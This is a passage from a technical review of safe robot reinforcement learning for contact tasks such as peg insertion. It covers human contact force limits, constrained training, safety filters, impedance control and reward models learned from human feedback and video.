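| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |

The limits double for a brief impact in which the person can move away, except on the face and skull, where the table allows no increase. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people and mark the point at which pressure begins to hurt. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

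A thin peg is likely to reach the pressure limit before the force limit. The flat end of an 8 mm peg has an area of 0.5 cm², so it reaches the pressure limit of 190 N/cm² at 95 N, well below the 140 N force limit for a hand. If the peg were tilted, its edge would reach that pressure at a lower force. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* cites earlier work that classed contact areas of 0.5 cm² as sharp, and ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot.

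A penalty computed at each policy step is also poorly suited to impacts. If an arm with an effective mass m hits a fixed hand at speed v, and the hand acts as a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is about

F = v √(mk)

DGUV's test device represents a hand with a spring of stiffness 75 N/mm. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hit it at 250 mm/s, the force would peak at about 119 N after 10 ms. A FORGE policy chooses an action only every 67 ms, so it could not react in time, and the engineer has to limit the speed in advance.

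ISO (2025) published a revised ISO 10218-2 in February 2025. It incorporates the former content of the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066, according to the foreword of the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025). The contact limits are now in Annex M, and methods for checking them are in Annex N. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the revised standard became a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. It covers workplaces closed to the public, so it does not apply to household robots.

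There is still disagreement about the right values. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began at loads below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, but that people could tolerate loads above them. ISO's draft technical report on machinery in general, *Safety of machinery* (2025), proposed just 22 N for sustained contact that may happen often, and 43 N for contact at most once a day. ISO has since sent the draft back to committee. ISO/TS 15066 itself, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), warned that its values would probably change.

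Force limits set to protect people can be too high to protect parts. A force of 140 N would be acceptable on a trapped hand if the pressure were low enough, but it would break all of Rah and Oh's plastic gears.

### What to report besides success

A success rate counts gentle and violent insertions equally, so the most useful extra figure is the share of trials that succeed without exceeding a stated force limit. FORGE's published averages do not provide that share, since an average peak of 12.8 N could mean that every trial peaked near 13 N, or that most peaked at 10 N and a few at 30 N.

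Evaluators should also report how long the force stayed above the limit and how many parts broke or slipped. They should include failed trials, since a robot may press hardest when a part is stuck. Huang and colleagues report the share of time above their power limit, and Rah and Oh count breakages and measure how far contact force exceeds the commanded limit. In their survey of safe learning, Zhang and colleagues add how fast the force rises and its impulse (force multiplied by time). They found no common benchmark that compares safety methods on the same contact task.

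Peak forces are comparable only if researchers measure them the same way. Noseworthy and colleagues average the peaks from all trials, while Nguyen and colleagues give the single highest value after removing spikes that last one or two readings. Comparing FORGE's 12.8 N with the reflex's 34 N therefore does not show which is gentler. For contact with people, DGUV calls for at least 1,000 readings a second and a specified filter. A robot that recorded force only at each of its 15 decisions a second could miss a 20-millisecond impact.

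## Limits enforced outside the reward

A force penalty is acceptable when the harm is wear on a gripper or a few extra newtons on a steel peg, because the engineer is willing to accept some of either to save time. It is a poor way to protect a trapped hand, because no amount of time saved would justify crushing it. A penalty can also stop working when another part of the reward changes, as the force penalty in the previous section did when the reward for success doubled.

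A limit in newtons or millimetres keeps its meaning when the rest of the reward changes. Engineers can enforce one during training by adjusting the penalty until the average violation is low enough. They can also add a program that corrects each action before the robot executes it, or configure the low-level controller so the policy can't command a large force.

### Letting training set the price

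A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost c_t, kept separate from the reward r_t. The engineer chooses a limit d, and training searches for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

For the peg, the cost could be 1 for every step with a contact force above 10 N, and the limit could be an average of two such steps per attempt. The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which trains the policy on r − λc and adjusts the weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as it goes:

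1. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and the program calculates their average total cost, C.
2. The learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the return from r − λc.
3. The program updates the multiplier, with a step size η, and the cycle repeats:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Suppose λ starts at 0.1 and η is 0.05. If the first batch averages 8 steps above 10 N, λ rises to 0.1 + 0.05 × (8 − 2) = 0.4. If the next batch averages 4, λ rises to 0.5. If the third averages 1, λ falls to 0.45. Ideally, λ settles where the average just meets the limit of 2 steps. It falls to zero if the policy stays within the limit without a penalty.

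With a fixed penalty, the engineer chooses the weight on force and finds out after training how much force the policy uses. A multiplier, λ, lets the engineer choose the amount of force instead, and training finds the weight. In the earlier example, the weight at which pressing stopped being worthwhile rose from about 0.15 to 0.30 when the reward for success doubled. A multiplier could make that adjustment automatically. Using the final value of λ as a fixed penalty weight would give much the same objective, so the main advantage of a multiplier is that the engineer doesn't have to guess the weight.

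### What an average permits

The limit applies to the average over many attempts, so it permits rare, severe violations. Suppose the average amount by which peak force exceeds 10 N is limited to 1 N. A policy that peaks at 11 N on every attempt meets this limit, and so does one that stays below 10 N on 99 of every 100 attempts but hits the socket with 110 N on the other.

Counting the steps above 10 N doesn't solve this, since a step at 110 N then counts the same as a step at 11 N. Discounting can also give later violations too little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 steps a second, a violation ten seconds into an attempt counts only 22% as much as one at the start, although a robot may well press hardest at the end, when it seats the peg.

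An engineer could instead require that no more than one attempt in 100 exceeds 20 N, but this would not limit the force on that one attempt. The multiplier also responds only after violations, so a robot that learns on hardware may break many parts before its policy meets the limit.

### SafeVLA and its successors

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They trained it in simulated homes to find objects, pick them up, or do both ("fetch"). Violations included repeated collisions in corners, damage to nearby fragile items and contact with dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation counted as 1 point.

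The table compares their policy with one trained only for task success and one trained with a fixed penalty on the same costs. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

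The fixed penalty did not improve safety when the robot picked up objects, and it reduced success in the fetch task by 15 points. A badly chosen weight could explain both results, so a further test with several fixed weights is more informative. In that test, the adjustable multiplier achieved a higher success rate than any fixed weight that met the same cost limit.

These results are less reassuring in absolute terms. Each limit was set at 20% of the cost that the reward-only policy reached in training, so a higher cost there produces a looser limit. The fetch policy still averaged 8.1 violations per errand. The paper also reports that its method eliminated runs with a total cost above 10 and cut the worst cost to a thirty-fifth of the reward-only policy's. Given the fetch policy's average, it is hard to see how the first claim could hold for that task. The pick-up policy was also run on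 a real two-armed robot, but the paper provides videos of this rather than success rates.

*SafeDojo* (2026) reports rates on real robots. Its policy practises inside a learned video model that predicts what the cameras would show after each action, so unsafe exploration there causes no physical harm. A small network estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest estimates, which emphasises the run's worst moments rather than its total. The cost limit is 0.2, and the multiplier's step size is 0.05.

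*SafeDojo* tested each method ten times on each of five tasks with Franka arms, with a box placed in the robot's way. Its own policy completed 76% of the trials, and 70% without touching the box. The paper's version of SafeVLA completed 40%, and 36% without contact. The most successful method without a safety limit completed 66%, but only 22% without contact, so its success rate alone would have been very misleading. *SafeDojo* and SafeVLA also differ in how they train, so the gap between them is weak evidence about their constraints.

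An adjustable multiplier still needs tuning. *SafeDojo* made only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left little time to correct a bad starting value. On one simulated task, the policy succeeded without a collision in 58% of trials when the multiplier started at 0.2, 38% when it started at 0.1, and 26% when it started at 0.6. In a separate test on that task, the rate of collision-free success was about the same with a fixed multiplier (46%) as with an adjustable one (48%).

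Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a multiplier penalises risk throughout training, which can make a policy timid even where it is in no danger. They train a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. In their notation, ℓ(s) is positive in a safe state and negative in an unsafe one, and the network estimates

V(s) = max over policies of minₜ γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

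Training depends on an estimate of the lowest safety margin the robot would encounter if it acted as safely as possible from state s. Where this estimate is well above zero, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, it does not use the task reward and moves the policy towards safer actions.

They tested this on a simulated arm reaching past an upright cylinder and counted a success only if the arm broke no safety rule. Their method succeeded in 45% of trials with an average safety cost of 3.5, compared with 34% and 13.4 for SafeVLA. When they used the same safety estimate as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty on a wheeled robot, success fell from 54% to 33% and the cost rose slightly, which supports their objection. But their arm still failed or broke a rule in more than half its trials, and nothing corrects its actions after training.

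### Correcting each action

A safety filter does correct actions while the robot is running. The policy proposes an action, and the filter replaces it with the closest action that keeps a stated condition true. A common choice is a control barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive when state x is safe. For collision avoidance, h can simply be the distance to an obstacle. The filter then solves

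minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

where u_policy is the proposed action, u the corrected one and α a constant. The condition limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining margin. For a robot that acts in steps, a simple version is

h_next ≥ (1 − a) h

With a = 0.1, the robot may close at most 10% of the remaining distance in one step. If it is 20 mm from a surface and the policy commands a move 5 mm closer, the filter reduces the move to 2 mm. The filter doesn't change a move 1 mm closer or any move away from the surface. The next step may cover at most 1.8 mm, and the one after that 1.62 mm. If the robot makes the maximum move each time, it is 7.0 mm away after 10 steps and 2.4 mm away after 20, and it never reaches the surface.

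That is what an engineer wants near a person's hand, but a peg has to touch the rim of its hole. For insertion, the engineer could put the barrier on force instead, with h = F_max − F. If the limit is 10 N and the current force is 6 N, the margin is 4 N, and the force may rise by at most a tenth of that, 0.4 N, in the next step. If the contact behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the force rises by 0.4 N when the peg moves 0.02 mm. If the true stiffness is twice what the engineer assumed, the same movement adds 0.8 N.

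With a force barrier, the filter also doesn't slow the peg before impact, because the margin is the full 10 N whether the peg is 20 mm or 0.1 mm above the rim. In their survey of safe learning, Zhang and colleagues note that a single barrier function often stops being valid when the type of contact changes. An engineer could use a speed limit near the rim and a force barrier after contact, but the filter would then have to detect contact reliably.

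The guarantee also depends on the sensors' accuracy. FORGE's estimate of the socket's position can be wrong by 5 mm. When the estimated distance is 5 mm, the peg may already be touching the surface, and the filter would let it move another 0.5 mm. On a stiff arm, that movement could produce 10 N of contact force. The engineer can subtract the largest possible error from h, but the robot may then stop up to 10 mm short of the surface.

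### A filter on a general-purpose robot policy

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier filter called AEGIS to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. A vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to get in the way. Depth cameras then locate the object, and the program fits one ellipsoid around it and another around the robot's hand. The filter corrects any movement that would bring the two ellipsoids together too quickly. The calculation takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

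The hand will provably never hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object, the cameras capture all of it, and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the object and the hand. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the arm, and it assumes that time is continuous and that the hand moves as commanded.

In 1,600 simulated trials, the filter raised the share of trials without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success improved partly because the unfiltered robot knocked over obstacles, which then blocked its target. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, including naming the wrong obstacle and underestimating its size. The program discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre to remove stray points, but some of the discarded points may belong to the obstacle.

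*SafeDojo* tested the same filter on a different policy and found a much less favourable trade-off between safety and task success. Averaged over its 16 training-level tasks, the share of trials without a collision rose from 64% to 82%, but task success fell from 52% to 32%. Hu and colleagues suggest that one reason for such failures is that the filter can push the arm into positions the policy rarely encountered in training, such as higher above the table, where the policy may behave erratically.

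### ATACOM

Training the policy with the safety layer already in place should reduce that problem. ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold") does this by redefining the policy's actions. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the method's developers, describes the resulting action space as one in which every action is safe.

Suppose the peg must stay at a distance h ≥ 0 from a surface. One way to build in the constraint is to introduce an extra number μ, known as a slack variable, and require that

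h = μ²

On a graph of h against μ, the permitted points form a U-shaped curve whose lowest point is at h = 0. The policy chooses how fast to move along this curve instead of choosing a velocity towards the surface, and no movement along the curve can make h negative. The curve is almost flat near the bottom, so the peg slows down as it approaches the surface.

With several joints and constraints, the curve becomes a higher-dimensional surface, called a manifold. At each step the program finds the directions tangent to the manifold, along which the constraints continue to hold, and the policy chooses among them. A learning algorithm can then explore at random without having to learn the constraints by violating them.

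A digital controller, however, moves in short straight lines, which leave the curve. If the peg starts 4 mm from the surface, with μ = 2, a single step that reduces μ by 1.5 changes h by 2 × 2 × (−1.5) = −6 mm, so the peg would end up 2 mm inside the surface. Three steps that each reduce μ by 0.5, with the direction recalculated each time, leave it only 0.5 mm inside. ATACOM therefore adds a correction that pulls the robot back towards the curve. Its developers say a digital controller can't eliminate violations but can make them arbitrarily small.

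The method assumes that the engineer can write each constraint as a differentiable function, and that the robot can carry out the chosen velocity or acceleration accurately. In the original version, the constraints can depend only on things the robot controls directly, such as its joint positions, and not on the position of a moving person. An extension allows constraints that depend on things the robot does not control, but it guarantees safety only one step at a time, so an arm could avoid a person's hand at every step and still end up trapped between the hand and a wall.

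Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses learned distance functions for shapes that are hard to describe with a formula, including in tasks that involve people. The guarantee depends on how accurate those functions are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) proves that violations stay bounded under disturbances and reports that a real robot learned to play air hockey. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) places ATACOM after a general-purpose policy and covers critical parts of the arm with spheres to calculate distances. It notes that the robot's state can change faster than the policy chooses actions, so checking only once per action could be too late.

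### Limiting force in the controller

An impedance controller can limit force without predicting contact at all, because the static force is just the stiffness times the distance to the target. If the stiffness is 600 newtons per metre and the program never places the target more than 20 mm from the hand, the force can't exceed

600 × 0.02 = 12 N

The cap applies to anything the peg touches, including objects no camera has detected. A steady 12 N is well below the 140 N limit for a person's hand, but it could still exceed the pressure limit. If the edge of a tilted peg touched only 0.05 cm² of skin, the pressure would be 240 N/cm².

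The calculation assumes a slow arm and a controller that behaves like the intended spring. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits a surface with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre at 100 mm/s, the impact formula from the previous section gives a peak of about 24 N, twice the static cap. The engineer therefore has to limit speed as well. If the program applies the 20 mm limit to each axis separately, a diagonal command can also exceed the cap, reaching √3 × 12, or about 21 N.

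The force cap applies even when the task needs more. The snap-fit buckle that Noseworthy and colleagues tested needs 15 N to close, so a robot capped at 12 N could not close it by steady pressing.

### How the choice of controller affects learning

Before impedance control became common in robot learning, many researchers had policies output motor torques directly. In 2019, Varin and colleagues compared four choices of policy output. In the simplest, the policy set the torque at each joint. In the second, it set target joint positions, which a spring-like controller followed. The third, inverse dynamics, added a model of the arm to compute the torques for the desired joint motion. The fourth, impedance control, also used such a model, but the policy set a target for the hand.

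The experiments used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, to train a simulated arm on three tasks. The table gives the number of steps, in millions, needed to reach 80% of each task's goal, measured by average nail depth, insertion success or distance pushed.

| Algorithm and task | Impedance | Inverse dynamics | Joint positions | Torques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, hammering | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
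| PPO, peg insertion | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| PPO, pushing | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| SAC, hammering | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| SAC, peg insertion | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| SAC, pushing | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.90 | not within 5 |

Impedance control learned fastest in all six comparisons, though sometimes only narrowly. Softness is only part of the reason, because the rewards depended on where the peg, nail or block was, and a policy that moves the hand directly doesn't have to learn which joint angles produce a given hand position. The researchers switched off gravity for hammering and insertion because the torque policies couldn't learn with it. They noted that the torque policies moved more aggressively and appeared to collide uncontrollably, but they did not report contact forces, so the experiment is better evidence about learning speed than about safety.

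A fixed stiffness is a compromise, because a robot may need to be firm in one direction and soft in another. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) let the policy choose the stiffness as well as the hand's movement. They compared this with five other action spaces on three tasks, which were following a path, opening a door and wiping a surface. Variable stiffness wasn't needed for a high reward on the first two tasks, but it earned more than the alternatives on wiping, where the robot had to maintain the right pressure while moving.

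A policy that can vary its stiffness could stay soft sideways while it searches for the hole, then stiffen along the hole once the peg is aligned. But the force cap depends on both the stiffness and how far the target can be from the robot's actual position, so the policy would control one of the two. If it can raise the stiffness to 2,000 newtons per metre, a 20 mm limit on that distance allows 40 N. The engineer has to base the cap on the highest stiffness the policy can choose.

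Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space*, leave the stiffness to the fast controller instead. It changes according to

dK/dt = β|ε| − γ

where K is the stiffness, ε combines the errors in position and speed, and β and γ are constants. The arm stiffens when it fails to follow its target and relaxes when it succeeds. Ulmer and colleagues kept energy use out of the reward because each extra term needs tuning and can make learning worse. In their simulated tests, policies learned to open a door, lift an object and wipe a surface with less practice than with the alternatives. However, this rule could be risky for a fragile peg. If the peg jams, the error persists and the arm keeps getting stiffer, so the controller would need a maximum stiffness.

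Direct torque control is now unusual for contact-rich tasks. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, most learning methods output target positions, forces or stiffnesses and leave the torques to a controller. Larger models often work similarly. *SafeDojo*'s policies, for example, output small changes in the hand's position and angle.

### The four methods on the same peg

Suppose the peg is resting on the rim and the socket can withstand 10 N. The arm's stiffness is 600 N/m, and the policy sets a target 30 mm below the peg's current position, which would produce 18 N.

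| Method | What the engineer sets | What the arm does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.2 points per newton above 7.5 N | Presses at 18 N and loses 2.1 points per step | Other rewards outweigh the penalty |
| Constraint | An average of two steps above 10 N per attempt | Presses at 18 N, and frequent violations in training raise the multiplier | Rare attempts are far worse than average |
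| Filter | A maximum of 10 N | Presses at up to 10 N, with the target at most 16.7 mm away | The force or stiffness estimate is wrong |
| Controller | A target at most 20 mm away | Presses at 12 N | The arm hits the rim at speed |

Only the filter and the controller change what the robot does on the current attempt. A cap on the target's distance is in effect a simple filter, and reducing it to 16.7 mm would give the same 10 N limit. A more complex filter is justified when the limit has to vary, for example if the robot is allowed to push harder once the peg is aligned or must slow down near a person.

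The methods can also be combined. For the peg, a sensible arrangement would put a speed limit and a force cap in the controller, add a filter for people and obstacles, and use a small penalty to encourage gentler contact below the cap. The penalty should also cover corrections made by the filter, as in Huang and colleagues' energy budget. Otherwise the policy may learn to command 18 N all the time and leave the filter to reduce it.

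### Objections to hard limits

The most common complaint is that limits make robots too cautious, and a robot that avoids collisions by failing its task isn't much use. The AEGIS filter lowered success from 52% to 32% in one case, but such a drop isn't inevitable, since the same filter raised success for Hu and colleagues' policy. Better position estimates would allow smaller margins, and training with the filter in place would expose the policy to the situations the filter creates. Tayal and Nambi's results suggest that applying safety pressure only near danger also helps.

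Unmodelled hazards are harder to deal with. AEGIS handles one obstacle at a time, and *SafeDojo*'s collision labels record whether the robot touched something but not how hard. A policy can satisfy either limit and still crush the object it is holding. The controller's force cap offers some protection because it doesn't depend on recognising the hazard, but it doesn't protect against a hot surface or a knife in the gripper. In their survey of long-horizon manipulation, Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from tests that merely went well, and they find little formal support for long tasks that involve contact. A proof about two ellipsoids covers only the ellipsoids, so its value in a kitchen depends on test results for the cameras.

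Someone still has to choose the limits. SafeVLA's limit, 20% of another policy's cost, is as arbitrary as a penalty weight. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) instead adds numerical safety limits based on outside references to existing simulated tasks, and it reports that some successful runs broke them. On one group of tasks, further training on these safety labels raised a policy's safety rate from 85.0% to 90.8%. For the peg, breakage tests can supply a force limit, but no comparable measurement can set the penalty per newton.

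## Rewards learned from people and images

The rewards described so far are formulas that need measurements such as the peg's depth or the force on the socket. These aren't always available; a robot with only a wrist camera, for example, has no direct measurement of the peg's depth. For some goals, such as a neatly folded shirt or a cable that sits properly in its clip, nobody has a simple formula. A person can often judge the result by looking, so an engineer can use people's examples and judgements to train a reward model, a network that computes the reward.

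### Success classifiers

The simplest reward model is a success classifier, which takes a camera image and outputs the probability p that the task is complete. People supply labelled example images, and training minimises a loss of −log p for each success and −log(1 − p) for each failure. For an image of a half-inserted peg, labelled as a failure, the loss is 2.3 if the network outputs p = 0.9 and 0.1 if it outputs p = 0.1. During the robot's training, the program gives a sparse reward when p passes a threshold.

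In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect success in each of their assembly tasks. An operator moved the robot by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which usually took around five minutes. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test data, and the researchers collected extra examples where a classifier kept making mistakes.

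That accuracy may overstate how reliable the reward is, because the program checks many images in each attempt. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 1% of failure images, and a failed attempt produces 100 of them. If the errors were independent, 63% of failed attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) would earn the reward at least once. Successive images look alike, so real errors cluster and the share would be lower. Requiring several positive classifications in a row removes isolated errors, but it doesn't help with a peg that jams just above its final depth and looks seated in every image. The failure examples need to include such near misses as well as pegs lying on the table.

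### Comparing two attempts

A classifier doesn't distinguish a neat insertion from a clumsy one. People can express that difference by comparing pairs of attempts, which is often easier than giving each attempt a score. The usual way to turn their choices into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives attempts A and B total rewards of R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

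P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts a 73% probability that the person will prefer A. If the person actually chooses B, perhaps because A scraped the socket, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.3. Training then moves the two scores towards each other in proportion to the 73% probability the model gave to A. With a step size of 0.5, A falls to 1.63 and B rises to 1.37, which lowers the predicted probability for A to 57%. Because the scores come from a network, the change also affects other attempts that resemble A or B, so the model can score attempts that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots this way, using people's choices between short video clips.

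Only the difference between two clips' scores affects the predicted preference. If three people in four prefer A, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can bring back the hovering problem. A constant of 0.1 gives a robot that hovers for 200 steps 15 more points than one that finishes at step 50. The engineer therefore has to fix the constant in some other way, or have people compare whole attempts of different lengths.

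### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, under which the demonstrated behaviour scores at least as well as the alternatives. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so each method needs a further assumption to choose among them. One common assumption is that people choose high-reward behaviour more often than low-reward behaviour, but don't always choose the best. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, point out that most of these methods also need new demonstrations whenever the task changes.

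Much recent robot work uses elapsed time as a proxy for progress. In a successful video of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, and a network learns to predict the label from the images so far. ReWiND, a 2025 method that several later ones build on, also trains on videos that run forwards and then backwards, so that the network learns to lower its prediction when a robot loses progress.

Time is a poor measure of progress when the demonstrator has to search. Suppose a person takes 4 seconds to bring the peg to the rim, 4 seconds to find the hole and 2 seconds to push the peg in. The images from the search look much the same, but their labels rise from 0.4 to 0.8. A network that can't tell them apart does best by predicting about 0.6 for all of them, so the reward gives the robot no guidance during the search, when it needs it most.

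Successful demonstrations also contain hesitations and mistakes, which this labelling counts as progress. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the time labels nor a reward model. Its method links similar-looking states from different attempts into a graph and calculates the fewest steps from each state to a recorded success. The policy then imitates each stretch of recorded movement with a weight that depends on how much it reduced that number. Pauses get no weight, but useful stretches of failed attempts still count. After a few rounds of data collection, the method reached 91% success on four precise tasks, including memory-stick insertion. However, the graph covers only situations similar to those in the data, and its shortest path may not be the gentlest because path length doesn't account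 for force.

### Taking over from the robot

People can also help while the robot is training. HIL-SERL, a system built by Luo and colleagues, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then lets the robot practise. An operator watches and takes control with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble. The program stores these corrections with the demonstrations. Half of every training batch comes from that store, and half comes from the robot's practice, including the corrected stretches.

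The corrections make success common enough to learn from, but they don't change the reward, which still comes from the success classifier, with a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. The policy doesn't have to copy the operator, so it can find a faster way to do the task. But Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the learning algorithm then overestimates the value of the earlier states.

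HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each task below. The table gives its training time and compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning. For most tasks, the imitation policy learned from about as many attempts and corrections as HIL-SERL did. For the last two, it learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively, without corrections.

| Task | Training | Imitation success | Time per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
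|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 / 4.8 s |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 / 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 / 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 / 4.2 s |
| IKEA shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 77% | 6.5 / 2.7 s |
| IKEA shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 5.0 / 2.4 s |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 / 2.4 s |
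| Fit a car dashboard panel, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 / 8.8 s |
| Hand over an object, two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 / 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 / 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | not reported |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 / 3.8 s |

A perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, but it is still remarkable for policies that learned on real hardware, mostly in under three hours. Without human demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at the three tasks tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time, succeeded in 48% of memory-card insertions and never fitted the dashboard panel.

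HIL-SERL's reward had no force term. Too much force tends to tilt the memory card in the gripper and spoil the insertion, so the success classifier indirectly discouraged excessive force. The same reward would do little to stop a robot pressing too hard on a steel peg that stays straight. For contact tasks, HIL-SERL also used an impedance controller that limited the distance between the arm and its target position. The computer that the robot assembled started up, which is some evidence that the policies were gentle enough.

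### What has followed HIL-SERL

*Science Robotics* published the work in 2025, and later projects have extended it in several ways. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two that apply human corrections to vision-language-action models. ConRFT combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and HAPO uses interventions to steer the model away from poor movements.

In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each intervention. They treat a takeover as evidence that the robot's previous few actions were bad, and lower the estimated value of up to ten of them. They also use successful human experience to learn a separate estimate of how promising each state is, and penalise the main estimate when it falls below this one. Finally, they keep the policy's actions close to those that people have used in similar situations, without rewarding exact copies.

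Their robot reached 90% success on five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of training and ended at 91.7% to 100%. Their adaptation of HIL-SERL, with the same 20 demonstrations, reached only 0% to 16.7%. This is surprising given the table above, but the tasks and robot were different, and the original system often trained for longer. The comparison is therefore better evidence about learning quickly than about what HIL-SERL can eventually do. The restriction on actions didn't always help, since success at fitting a gear rose from 95% to 100% without it.

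*Learning to Absorb Corrections* (2026) combines human corrections with a learned measure of progress for camera-based insertion. Its reward is

r_t = p_{t+1} − p_t + 100 s_t

where p is the estimated progress and s is 1 when an attempt ends in success. These are the plain differences that can make a robot avoid a risky final step. In the earlier example, with a completion reward of 1, the robot needed a 31% chance of success before trying was worthwhile. If progress runs from 0 to 1, a completion reward of 100 lowers this to about 0.5%. The large bonus nearly removes the distortion, but it also makes a false success worth 100 times as much as all the progress before it.

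### General models that score a video

Training a separate reward model for each task takes time, so several groups have built general ones that score a video of a robot against a written instruction. One difficulty is that public robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations, from which a model learns little about when to give a low score.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from videos of successful robot trials. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. They then added robot trials that people had already scored, including real failures, which brought the training set to about 45,000 episodes.

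Their models give one score at the end of an episode, from 1 for no relevant change to 5 for perfect completion. A score of 4 means one minor requirement is missing. The researchers tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose scores a person had checked. Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5, both from 2025. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

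Even the smallest of these errors is large for peg insertion. A peg that stops just short of the bottom might deserve a 4 and a fully inserted one a 5, so the model would have to score each to within half a point to tell them apart.

Robometer trains on over a million videos from 21 kinds of robots, along with human videos, simulations and many failed attempts. It outputs three things:

- the robot's progress at each frame, from 0 to 1
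- the probability at each frame that the task is complete
- given two videos, the probability that the first is the better attempt

Comparing failed attempts with good demonstrations lets the model learn from failed videos without labels for how far each attempt got, because it only has to learn that the demonstration is better. Liang and colleagues also pair videos with instructions for other tasks and train the model to predict no progress for these mismatched pairs.

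The model was tested on 976 new videos from three institutions. One measure was whether predicted progress rose steadily during a successful video. Another, Kendall's tau, measured how well the model ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in the right order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Training | Progress rises during successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
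| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed videos | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure hardly changes while the second doubles. A model that only counted frames would score a perfect 1 on the first measure, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a reward model can recognise failure. On the same ranking measure, the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

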